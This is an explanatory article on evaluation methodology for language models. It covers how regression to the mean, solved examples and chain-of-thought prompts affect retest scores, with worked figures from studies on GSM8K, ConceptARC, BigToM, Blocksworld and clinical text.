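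The researchers also checked whether the partial solutions were responsible for the gains. For three of the models, they took date problems that had been solved only with this help and replaced the intermediate answers with empty placeholders such as "[VALUE]". The models still solved between 7.6% and 14.4% of them. An and colleagues treat this as close to zero, and it does show that most of the gain came from the supplied answers. But the models were set to give the same output every time, so repeating the original prompt should have corrected nothing, while new wording with no new information corrected roughly one item in eight. In the full test, each item could have up to five versions, which gave the models several opportunities to solve it by chance.

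### Two controls

The most useful control is to repeat the plain prompt on the selected tasks and measure the new prompt's gain from that repeat instead of from the first pass. In the example with 20 categories, if the new prompt scores 73% on the categories that first averaged 61.3%, the apparent gain is 11.7 points. A plain repeat would average 70%, so the prompt itself added only three points. The repeat covers only four or five categories, which adds about 225 answers to a first pass of 1,000.

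Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, repeated their plain prompt in this way, but for all of their tasks. They asked two AI tools to judge how demanding 12 school mathematics problems were. Seven weeks later they ran the same prompt again, followed immediately by a prompt with eight solved examples. Google's Gemini was right on 7 of the 12 problems both times the plain prompt was run, but on the second run it corrected three of its five errors and got three problems wrong that it had previously got right. An evaluator who retried only the five errors would have reported 10 out of 12, or 83%, for a tool whose accuracy was still 58%.

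The other tool, Coteach, got nine right at first, six on the repeat and nine with the examples, a gain of three over the repeat but none over the first pass. The repeat is the better baseline because Google had replaced Gemini's underlying model during the seven weeks, and Coteach's may have changed too. But with only 12 problems, a gain of three could easily be luck, and Gemini got only one more problem right with the examples.

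Evaluators should therefore run the plain repeat and the new prompt at the same time on the same model version. Clinical researchers do something similar in a crossover design, where each patient receives both the treatment and the control. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, an article on pain trials, notes that this design requires a pause between the two so that the first doesn't affect the second. With a language model, opening a new conversation for each prompt is normally enough. If the model gives identical answers to identical prompts, an exact repeat won't show how much scores vary with wording, so the evaluator can repeat the test with several plain rewordings instead.

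The second control is to give the new prompt to a random sample of the unselected tasks. This shows whether the prompt helps mainly with weak tasks or with all tasks, and whether it does any harm. The sample also needs a repeat run with the original prompt. In the worked example, the unselected categories would drop from 72.5% to 70% even with the same prompt, and an evaluator who compared the new prompt's results only with the first pass would wrongly blame the prompt for that drop.

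When questions are selected individually, the sample should come from the questions that the model answered correctly. In the NEJM test, losing 4% of o4-mini-high's 188 correct answers would have cancelled out the few-shot prompt's seven corrections. Detecting a loss that small takes a fairly large sample. A sample of 50 correct answers would include two such losses on average, with a 13% chance of including none.

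Evaluators can also make the selection more reliable by running the plain prompt several times and applying the rule to the average score, as Linden recommends for health programmes. With four runs of the worked example, only about one category in 20 would fall below 65%, instead of four or five. That category would still gain around six points by chance when re-tested, so the plain repeat remains necessary. The repeat must be a fresh run, because the runs used to select the category scored low partly by chance.

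## What solved examples add to a retest

If a few-shot retest beats a repeated zero-shot test by more than chance would explain, the solved examples probably helped. The right interpretation of the model's gain depends on how they helped. An example can show how to write the answer or which answers the scorer will accept. It can also clarify an ambiguous question or demonstrate a method that the model then copies.

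Solved examples can make a retest fairer by showing the format and which answers are accepted, since a person sitting the same exam would expect to know both. It is also fair for them to clarify the question if the first prompt left something out. But an example that demonstrates a method changes the task. If a model converts dates correctly after seeing a worked conversion, the result shows that it can follow a procedure but doesn't show that it could have found one itself.

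### Format and labels

A model that is only learning the answer format can appear to be learning the subject. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, grade-school math problems from GSM8K with up to 16 examples from the benchmark's training set. They extracted the model's answers either with a simple program that looked for the four hash signs the dataset puts before each answer, or by asking the model in a second request to state its final answer as a single number.

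| Solved examples | Program looks for the hash signs | Model restates its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% |

The examples taught the model to write hash signs rather than to do mathematics, which the middle column alone does not show. The model already scored 88.6% with no examples. Adding one instruction about the answer format had the same effect as the examples. With that instruction, a single example gave 83.3% under the first method and 83.4% under the second.

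Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a related fault in widely used evaluation software, which misread many zero-shot answers because it was built to read a different format. Once they fixed it, strong models in most cases did at least as well on GSM8K without examples as with them. Older and weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B still did better with examples, which suggests that these models did learn something about the reasoning.

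Before fixing the software, they had also replaced parts of the examples with "xxx". Examples that kept little more than the phrase "So the answer is" still raised the score. Evaluators can run the same check. If a stripped-down example produces most of the gain, the gain came from the format. Evaluators can also test for this with examples from another subject. Kojima and colleagues found that multiple-choice examples about common sense helped considerably on multiple-choice algebra, but much less on arithmetic problems that required a number.

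In classification tasks, a one-shot prompt carries an extra risk because it can show only one label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small base models eight examples all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. No model got more than 12% of these items right. With both labels among the examples, the models scored between 51% and 86%, and some had scored at least 90% with no examples. Changing one of the eight labels to "dog" raised Qwen3-8B from 0% to 42%. Chat formatting weakened the effect in one instruction-tuned model, but evaluators would still be wise to include every label at least once or list them all in the instructions.

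### Examples with wrong answers

The idea that examples mostly convey format and labels goes back to Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave language models 16 examples per prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores fell by only 2.6 points on average in classification tasks and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks, and generally stayed well above the zero-shot scores. For most of the models, scores fell further when the example inputs were replaced with unrelated sentences (3 to 16 points), or when the labels were replaced with random English words and the model had to produce the label itself (5 to 16 points).

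Later researchers narrowed this finding. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that the effect of correct labels varies with the prompt template and the size of the model. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that swapping the labels for their opposites lowered the scores of large models but not of small ones. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) pointed out that Min and colleagues had tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters and had used only 16 examples. They also noted that random labels do more harm as the number of examples grows. Kossen and colleagues measured the probability that a model gives to the correct label, which can drop before accuracy does. Random labels lowered this probability for LLaMa-2-70B on all nine tasks.

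Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training, identifying which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. LLaMa-2 models did better than chance after seeing examples. So a capable model can learn a new rule from a prompt, and evaluators can't assume that examples helped only by showing the format. They should also check the answers in their examples, since a mistake may well mislead a large model more than a small one.

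### Tasks that need an example

In some tasks, only the examples show the rule needed to answer. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses two such tasks, one with unknown operators and one with made-up words. Models scored near chance on both without examples and improved substantially with four or more. A selection rule would mark these tasks as weak, but their zero-shot scores don't measure ability, because the prompt didn't contain enough information to answer.

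Most cases are less clear. On the 500 questions about dates and clock times in *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), Gemma-2-9B rose from 12.0% with no examples to 36.8% with two and 41.4% with eight. Most of the gain came from the first two examples, as one would expect if the model mainly needed to see what kind of answer to give. But the examples matched the type of each question, so they may also have shown the model how to solve it, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from these scores.

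### The ConceptARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, which Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023, has 480 easier puzzles of this kind, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". People solved 91% of them. GPT-4, which received the grids as rows of numbers, solved 19% at temperature 0 and 25% at temperature 0.5. The prompt was zero-shot in that it contained no complete solved puzzle, though it did include the before-and-after pairs that are part of each puzzle.

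Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, suspected that this simple prompt gave GPT-4 too little information. They wrote a new one with detailed instructions and one solved puzzle, and allowed three guesses, as many as people had. GPT-4 then solved 33% at both temperatures, still far below the human score. With 480 puzzles, a gain of 8 to 14 points is too large to attribute to chance, so the score with the simple prompt probably understated GPT-4's ability. Because the instructions and the example were added together, it is impossible to tell from these results which of them helped.

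The instructions could easily have done most of the work. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, studied a simplified problem in which the solver has to infer d hidden numbers from noisy examples. They define the value of a description as the number of extra examples that would reduce the error by the same amount. If little else is known about the task and the description is certain to be about the right one, its value before any examples is roughly:

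c + d + 1

The value c measures how narrowly the description constrains each hidden number. With d = 5 and c = 100, the description is worth about 106 examples. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that it describes a different task, it is worth fewer than five, however precise it is. Examples then restore much of its value by showing whether it applies.

Adding new instructions and a solved example together may raise a model's score by more than the sum of their separate effects. To test this, an evaluator needs to compare four prompts: the plain one, one with only the new instructions, one with only the example, and one with both.

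In a second experiment, Mitchell and colleagues tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, on the 48 simplest puzzles. People solved 95% of these, and the text version of GPT-4 solved up to 69%. GPT-4V solved 11 (23%) with a one-shot prompt. Several of its wrong answers contained details from the solved example, so the researchers removed the example and tested the model again, and it solved 12 (25%). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the example either, because the zero-shot run took place in OpenAI's web application and let the model comment on each pair of grids before it saw the test grid.

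GPT-4V solved only seven of the puzzles both with and without the example. A tiered test that started zero-shot and used the one-shot prompt only on the 36 failures would have added four puzzles, for a score of 16 out of 48, or 33%. The example would have looked helpful, even though GPT-4V solved one fewer of the 48 puzzles with it than without it.

These results are for models from 2023. In December 2024, ARC's creator, François Chollet, reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on a set of unpublished ARC puzzles, using a very large amount of computation. His team has since moved on to harder versions.

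### Sixteen examples of unfamiliar arithmetic

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested whether more examples would close a gap of this kind. They asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, so 8 + 1 is written as 10. GPT-4 did much worse in these bases than in base 10. To check that it had understood the instructions, they also asked it which number follows another in each base, and GPT-4 usually did well on checks like this.

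The researchers then added up to 16 examples with written reasoning. The gap narrowed but remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the gains were flattening out towards 16 examples. In bases 11 and 16, the model did worse with one example than with none. The researchers suggest this may be because these bases need letters as extra digits. A one-shot retest would have made examples look useless there, while a retest with more examples would have shown some benefit.

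The solved examples had already shown the method, so the remaining gap is better evidence of a weakness than the zero-shot failure was. This evidence covers only one early version of GPT-4 and one kind of arithmetic. Wu and colleagues did not try few-shot prompts on their other ten tasks.

### When examples lower the score

Examples can lower a model's accuracy even if all of them are correct. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave models 32 example sentences labelled as positive or negative. They then reversed the meaning of the sentences, for instance by changing "can say" to "can't say", and updated the labels to match. With all 32 reversed, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. The accuracy of the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models hardly changed.

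The order of the examples also matters, but no order is safest for every model. When the researchers reversed 28 of the 32 sentences, Llama-2-7B did worst with the reversed ones closest to the question, while Llama-3.1-8B did worst with them at the start. Even unaltered examples don't help every model. On the study's hard logic problems, eight of them raised Qwen2.5-14B from 56.5% to 74.5%, but the newer Qwen3.5-9B fell from 73.3% to 71.5%.

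Adding more examples can also make performance worse. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on sorting software requirements into two types, with up to 160 examples. GPT-4o and three other models peaked at about 5 to 20 examples and then gradually declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral-7B kept improving, and the smallest model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, got worse from the start. GPT-4o showed the same rise and fall on a deception-detection task in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025).

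The best number of examples depends on the task as well as the model. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), one or three examples worked best for medical reasoning, and more were better for writing clinical text, but examples lowered scores on language-understanding tasks. If five examples don't raise a model's score on a task, the evaluator has learned only that those five didn't help that model.

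### Reasoning models

Solved examples may do more harm to models that already reason well without them. In the study by Pushkin and colleagues, Mathstral, a 2024 model trained for mathematics, scored 83.8% on GSM8K with no examples and at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset. With its own correct solutions as the examples, it scored up to 83.6%, so most of the drop seems to have come from imitating someone else's way of writing out a solution.

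DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), warns that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". It advises users to describe the problem and specify the output format instead, but gives no figures for the loss. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, measured the effect in five smaller open models. As examples for each question, they retrieved closely related problems with long solutions written by R1. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. These figures are rough because AIME has only 30 questions a year, but all five models also scored lower on GPQA Diamond's science questions.

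The models often treated the new question as if it were the one in the example. In one question, no chosen chair could have chosen chairs on both sides. The example had ruled out adjacent pairs, and the model wrongly applied that stricter rule to the chairs.

Solved examples can improve R1's accuracy, so DeepSeek's claim that they "consistently" degrade its performance is too strong. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment, and its accuracy rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with 30. The boundaries between the levels are partly a matter of convention, which a model can learn from examples but can't work out by reasoning.

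Newer models still gain from examples when they can't reason first. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% on a graph-tracking task when given 32 examples, with its reasoning switched off and its answers capped at 16 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues found that most language models used a precise description well only with reasoning switched on. Their task was artificial, but the result fits DeepSeek's advice. It makes sense to retest a reasoning model with better instructions first and to add examples as a separate step.

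### Where the examples may come from

Solved examples have to come from outside the scored items, because a model can copy an answer that is already in its prompt. Many benchmarks have a separate training set for this purpose. Min and colleagues drew their examples from such sets at random, usually five times, and averaged the results. Pushkin and colleagues did it ten times.

If a benchmark has no training set, evaluators can write new examples or set some items aside at random before the first pass. Items that the model failed in the first pass show exactly what it gets wrong, but using them as examples removes them from the retest, which can raise the score even if the model answers no more items correctly. If a model solves 30 of 50 items (60%) and the evaluator turns three of the failures into examples, the same 30 correct answers give a score of 30 out of 47, or 63.8%.

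Solved examples from other sources can also be too similar to the test questions. If an example solves a near-copy of a scored question, it shows the model the method and sometimes the answer. Evaluators should therefore check for such overlaps, especially if a program retrieves the most similar examples for each question.

Evaluators also should not pick examples by trying several sets on the scored items and keeping the best. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho objected that researchers had been choosing prompts using many extra labelled items, which someone with only a few examples would not have. When they chose prompts using only the few examples available, those prompts did barely better than randomly chosen ones.

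The same problem can arise with the number of examples. Tang and colleagues found the number that gave each model its highest score, then used that number when comparing the models with earlier systems on the same dataset. Their best model beat the previous best by 95% to 94% on a combined measure of precision and recall, and some or all of that lead could come from choosing the best-scoring number. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the number, source and order of the examples before the retest, or by tuning them on items left out of the final score.

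## What asking for reasoning adds, alone and combined with examples

Asking a model to reason step by step mainly changes how much it writes before it answers and, unlike a solved example, gives it no new information about the task. In 2022 this more than quadrupled text-davinci-002's score on MultiArith, but later results are much more mixed. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts still tend to help with calculation and logic, but they help much less with factual recall and often lower scores on tasks that are mostly careful reading. An evaluator who retests every weak task this way will see some scores rise and others fall, and the first-pass scores predict poorly which ones will rise.

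### How written steps help

A language model writes one token at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. If the model has to answer immediately, it must do all the work before the first token of the answer. If it writes out its reasoning first, each intermediate result becomes part of the input for the next step, so the model can use that result without working it out again. The total computation also grows with the length of the reasoning.

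*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4-Turbo on questions in which a coin starts heads up and each person in a list either flips it or doesn't. The model had to say whether the coin was still heads up at the end. To answer immediately, it has to count all the flips together, but if it writes down the state of the coin after each person, it only has to deal with one flip at a time. GPT-4-Turbo got 56.4% right with a plain prompt, little better than guessing, and 95.7% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

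The gain from asking for reasoning also depends on what else the prompt contains. On a set of nested arithmetic expressions, asking for reasoning raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 24.1% to 56.1%. When the prompt also explained that every intermediate result was a single digit, the model scored 45.6% without the request for reasoning and 42.8% with it. So before crediting a gain to reasoning, an evaluator should check whether a fuller description of the task would have produced much of it.

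### How they hurt

Every extra step is another chance for a mistake. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects itself, it will get all of ten steps right only 82% of the time. But errors in individual steps can't explain every failure. Stechly and colleagues listed all 118 single-digit calculations that their arithmetic task could require, and the five models they tested got every one right. GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions. The researchers conclude that it had not learned the procedure from the examples, although a model that lost its place in a long expression would fail in much the same way.

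Written reasoning can also include claims that the source text doesn't support. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real medical text, such as finding diagnoses in a patient's notes. They used OpenAI's o3 to check the written reasoning of four models on three of the harder tasks. It flagged claims with no support in the notes or in medical knowledge in 7.7% of GPT-4o's answers and in 23% to 28% of the other three models' answers. A clinician who reviewed a sample found cases where a model treated a patient's past condition as current.

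The losses grew with the length of the reasoning. For four models, the researchers grouped the items by reasoning length and compared each group's score with the plain-prompt score on the same items. GPT-4o lost roughly 5% of its plain-prompt score where its reasoning was shortest and 15% where it was longest. This is consistent with overthinking, in which a model reaches a good answer, keeps going and replaces it with a worse one. But a model may also write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

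Longer answers are more likely to hit the token limit or fail to parse, so a CoT retest needs its own count of cut-off and unparseable answers, even if the first pass had none.

### Which tasks benefit

In 2024, Zayne Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting and tested 14 models themselves. They found large gains on mathematics and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, CoT made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

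Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding*, found a similar split. Their benchmark has 26,698 multiple-choice questions on 66 subjects, many of them from Hong Kong school exams and quizzes. They tested each of 20 models with a direct question, with a request for reasoning, and with a solved example that included its reasoning. The average score fell from 57.0% to 54.4% with the request alone and to 53.9% with the example.

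The table shows how asking for reasoning, without giving examples, affected results in each question category, for three of the strongest models and for all 20 together. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Model | STEM | Social sciences | Humanities | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% → 79.7% | 70.4% → 74.1% | 68.6% → 69.1% | 67.9% → 68.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3% → 81.7% | 69.4% → 76.2% | 63.0% → 67.3% | 62.1% → 66.6% |
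| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% → 78.1% | 73.5% → 74.3% | 76.0% → 72.9% | 74.8% → 71.8% |
| Average of 20 models | 54.9% → 55.8% | 55.6% → 54.1% | 59.3% → 54.3% | 56.9% → 53.4% |

With CoT, 12 of the 20 models improved in STEM, but only three did in the humanities. Cao and colleagues point out that many of the questions outside STEM depend on local knowledge, which a model can't work out by reasoning if it never learned it. That explains why CoT didn't help on those questions, but it doesn't explain why CoT lowered scores.

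At least one of the losses looks like a scoring problem. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 58.7% to 49.8% with the request and to 39.6% with the solved example, while the older Llama-3-70B went from 59.2% to 58.2% and then 60.5%. Two such similar models are unlikely to differ that much in how well they reason about the same questions. The researchers extracted answers by matching text patterns, which may have missed the way the newer model phrased its answers.

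CoT did even worse on clinical text. Of the 95 models Wu and colleagues tested, 82 scored lower with it, and none of the other 13 gained more than 2.2 points. GPT-4o's score, an average of several metrics that each run from 0 to 100, fell from 44.2 to 40.7. The researchers also retested four models using four alternative versions of the prompts with and without CoT for each task, and CoT lowered all four models' scores. Unusable answers probably explain part of the drop, since a later analysis in the study had to exclude models that gave valid responses less than 90% of the time under CoT. But reasoning also has less to add on most of these tasks, which involve finding and labelling what a document already contains.

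In some tests CoT has no effect. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tried to reproduce the original gains with six models and 750 hand-checked questions. They used the same sentence as Kojima and colleagues, and the average improvement was 0%. Of the results they single out, only one was statistically significant, a loss of 11.3 points for Llama-3-70B on a set of yes-or-no questions. Six models and five benchmarks make 30 comparisons, so one or two would look significant by chance.

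This result is weaker evidence against CoT than it seems, because the plain prompt let the models reason. It told them only to put the final answer after four hash signs. GPT-4o wrote 531 characters on average without a request for reasoning and 931 with one, so the study mostly compared some reasoning with more reasoning. However, the researchers report that the result also held for GPT-3.5, which often answered without writing out any reasoning. The questions also leaned towards common sense and general knowledge, and the largest average gain, 2.8 points, came on the numerical benchmark.

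Researchers at the Wharton School reached a compatible conclusion in 2025. For models without built-in reasoning, CoT raised average scores a little but also made answers more variable and sometimes caused errors on questions the model would otherwise have got right.

### Does a low score predict a gain?

Tiered elicitation assumes that weak tasks have the most to gain from a better prompt. In the Hong Kong averages, STEM had the lowest first-pass score and was the only category that improved. This seems to support the assumption, but STEM is also where one would expect reasoning to help, so the averages don't show whether STEM improved because its first-pass score was low or because its tasks suit reasoning.

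STEM was the strongest category for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the one where chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting helped them most. The higher GPT-4o's first-pass score in a category, the more it gained, from 4.7 points in its best category down to 0.4 in its worst. A tiered test that gave GPT-4o a CoT retest only in its weakest category would have shown almost no gain, suggesting that the prompt didn't matter, and would have missed the larger gain in STEM.

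Comparing whole models doesn't support the assumption either. When Wu and colleagues grouped their models by plain-prompt score, the weaker groups lost more from CoT than the stronger ones. A model needs some skill to produce reasoning worth following, and a low score may mean it lacks that skill.

Task type is therefore a better predictor of whether CoT will help than a low score, which shows only that there is room for improvement. It is still imperfect, since seven of the 20 models in Hong Kong scored lower with CoT even in STEM. Before running a CoT retest, evaluators can read a sample of items and ask whether a person would need scratch paper. If so, CoT is worth trying even if the first-pass score was respectable. If the items mostly test recall or finding something in a document, improving the instructions is a more promising first step.

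### Testing examples and reasoning together

Many retests use solved examples that include their reasoning, so they add both examples and reasoning at once. Separating the two effects takes a two-by-two design with four prompts: a plain one, one that only asks for reasoning, one with examples that give only answers, and one with the same examples and their reasoning.

The four scores show whether the two changes help each other. The evaluator works out how much reasoning adds when there are examples, then subtracts how much it adds when there are none:

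interaction = (both − examples only) − (reasoning only − plain)

If the interaction is zero, the two gains add up. If it is positive, the combination improves the score by more than the sum of the separate gains, and if it is negative, by less. The interaction is calculated from four measured scores, so its standard error is about twice that of a single score.

Three studies of GPT-4 make the calculation possible, with very different results. The first, *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023), introduced BigToM, a benchmark of short stories about what people believe. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The model must either predict what she will do from what she saw ("forward action") or infer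 what she believed from what she did ("backward belief"). Each question type had 200 stories, and the scores below count a story only if the model answered both versions correctly. Some stories also state the character's initial belief.

The second study, by Stechly and colleagues, also tested models on Blocksworld, a classic planning problem. In its simplest form, several blocks lie on a table and the model has to write out the moves that build them into a particular stack. The third study is *Benchmarking GPT-4 on Algorithmic Problems* (Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, 2024). In its arithmetic task, the model has to calculate the value of nested formulas. One of the shortest is ((−21 + 47) × (38 × −69)).

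| GPT-4 test | Plain | Reasoning only | Examples only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM, backward belief, starting belief not stated | 40% | 38% | 53% | 58% | +7 |
| BigToM, backward belief, starting belief stated | 40% | 40% | 49% | 65% | +16 |
| BigToM, forward action, starting belief not stated | 79% | 87% | 98% | 100% | −6 |
| Blocksworld, single stack | 3.8% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 59.3% | +49 |
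| Nested arithmetic | 4% | 49% | 8% | 29% | −24 |

The −6 interaction on forward action arises because scores can't exceed 100%. Asking for reasoning added eight points on its own and the example added 19, so the combined prompt would have had to score 106% for the two gains to add up in full. When one of the prompts already scores close to 100%, the interaction is weak evidence about whether the two methods work well together.

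### What GPT-4 learned from one story

Gandhi and colleagues report that giving one solved story as an example consistently improved the scores of all the models they tested, while asking for reasoning alone did not. A solved story with its reasoning written out also helped consistently. On the backward-belief questions, the interaction of 16 points is more than twice its standard error of about seven. The interaction of seven points could easily be chance.

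The example helped on some versions of the stories and hurt on others, which the combined scores don't show. When the starting belief was not stated, the example raised GPT-4's accuracy from 53% to 85% on the versions in which the character misses the change, but lowered it from 86% to 68% on the versions in which the character notices. The example came from a story in which the character misses the change, and it seems to have pushed GPT-4 towards assuming that characters don't know what has happened. With the reasoning included, the two figures were closer, at 75% and 83%. An evaluator who retested only the stories in which the character misses the change would have seen the 32-point gain but not the 18-point drop on the other versions.

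Gandhi and colleagues warn that copying the template of the worked reasoning is enough to solve most of the items, so the higher score may not mean that GPT-4 had become better at understanding people. They therefore treat the example without reasoning as the fairer comparison with human participants, who had also seen a solved item but not the reasoning behind it. People got 82% of the backward-belief questions right when the character noticed the change and 72% when the character missed it.

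### When examples supply the method, and when they get in the way

In Blocksworld, asking for reasoning alone raised GPT-4's score by only about one percentage point, and giving it examples with just the answers raised it by five. When the examples also explained a procedure for stacking the blocks, GPT-4 solved 59.3% of the 261 problems. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus showed the same pattern, but combining reasoning and examples added less beyond the sum of their separate gains, about 21 points for GPT-4-Turbo and eight for Claude 3 Opus.

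But these gains did not extend far beyond the examples, which showed stacks of two and three blocks. The test problems went up to 20 blocks, and accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew, although the procedure is the same at any height. Stechly and colleagues infer that the models were matching the pattern of the examples and had not learned the method behind them.

They also argue that the examples have to be very close to the test problems, but the evidence for this is less clear. GPT-4 still scored 51.3% with a more general prompt, which showed how to take apart any arrangement of blocks and rebuild it. Claude 3 Opus scored higher with that prompt (37.1%) than with the specialised one (24.5%). With an even more general prompt, which explained how to check each move in any planning problem, GPT-4 scored 6.9%. So the models did need a procedure for moving blocks, but not necessarily one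 written for this exact type of problem. Evaluators who use worked examples should report the retest score separately for items that are longer or harder than the examples, because a single average depends on how many such items the test contains.

On nested arithmetic, examples and reasoning interfered with each other. GPT-4 scored 49% when it was only asked to think step by step, and at most 29% after seeing three formulas solved in steps. The same happened on the study's other two tasks, lists of numbers and algebra, with interactions of −26 and −23. GPT-4 could evidently break down a formula without examples. The three examples were simpler than most of the test formulas, and GPT-4 may have copied working that was too brief for the harder ones. Scoring may also have contributed, because the test without examples used a second call to get the final answer in a readable form.

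An evaluator who went straight from the plain prompt to the combined one would have reported a rise from 4% to 29% and called the retest a success, even though adding a single sentence to the plain prompt would have raised the score to 49%.

### The LSAT logic games

*Lost in the Logic* (Malik, 2024), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, reports another case in which adding examples lowered the score. Until August 2024, the American law school admission test (LSAT) included logic puzzles, such as assigning six cookbooks to two publishing seasons under a list of rules. On 43 of these questions, GPT-4 scored 47% when asked to reason but given no examples. The best of four prompts with worked solutions scored 38%.

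That comparison exaggerates the harm. Malik picked this type of puzzle because GPT-4 did unusually well on it when asked to reason without examples, so regression to the mean would tend to lower its score on any new measurement. Over the full set of 413 questions, GPT-4 scored 30.0% with a plain prompt, 33.0% with a request for reasoning and 28.3% with one worked solution. It still did worse with the worked solution, but the loss was smaller. Malik did not test examples without their reasoning, so it is impossible to calculate the interaction or tell which part of the combined prompt lowered the score.

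The thesis suggests that the puzzles are too varied for one worked solution to suit them all. Some are best solved by drawing conclusions from the rules first, while others are quicker to solve by checking each answer in turn. Results from GPT-3.5 fit this explanation. Its best prompts with examples did much better than the prompt without examples on the easiest puzzles, but some did worse on the hardest.

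Malik also retried only the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. After being told that its answer was incorrect, the model wrote down what might have gone wrong and tried again. It corrected 11 of 24 errors, which raised its total from 19 to 30 out of 43, or 70%. But each question had five options, and the feedback ruled out one of them. Random guessing among the other four would have corrected about six errors. The reflections probably helped, but the 70% is not comparable with a score from a single attempt.

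### What remains for reasoning models

Reasoning models already reason without being asked, so asking them to adds little. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, using a plain prompt, a prompt that assigned the model a role, and a chain-of-thought prompt. Accuracy varied across prompts by only 0.1 points for OpenAI's o3, 0.3 for the earlier o1, and at most 1.6 for the other models. The small effect is more surprising for models without built-in reasoning. It may be partly due to the required answer format, a fixed structure with a confidence score and a difficulty rating, which may have left little room for written reasoning.

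*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* reports a somewhat larger effect. On 1,317 grade-school mathematics problems, asking for reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 94.0% to 96.4%, reducing errors from 79 to 48. GPT-4o gained five points, but on only 100 problems. The paper's sole author ran each prompt once and identifies the GPT-5 model as a preview version from October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released a model of that name. The results suggest little more than that asking for reasoning did no harm on easy mathematics.

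On clinical text, asking for reasoning did lower scores, even for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 points in the study by Wu and colleagues. The same study offers a more useful comparison because it tested several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning both on and off. The table gives their average scores under the two prompts.

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off, plain prompt | Reasoning off, CoT prompt | Reasoning on, plain prompt | Reasoning on, CoT prompt |
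|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
| 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 30B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |

With the plain prompt, switching on built-in reasoning raised every model's score, by between 1.7 and 6.1 points. Asking for reasoning in the prompt lowered the score in nine of the ten comparisons. So reasoning did help with clinical text in this study, and the problem was the instruction to write it out as part of the answer. Training probably makes built-in reasoning better, and keeping it separate from the final answer also makes that answer easier for a program to read.

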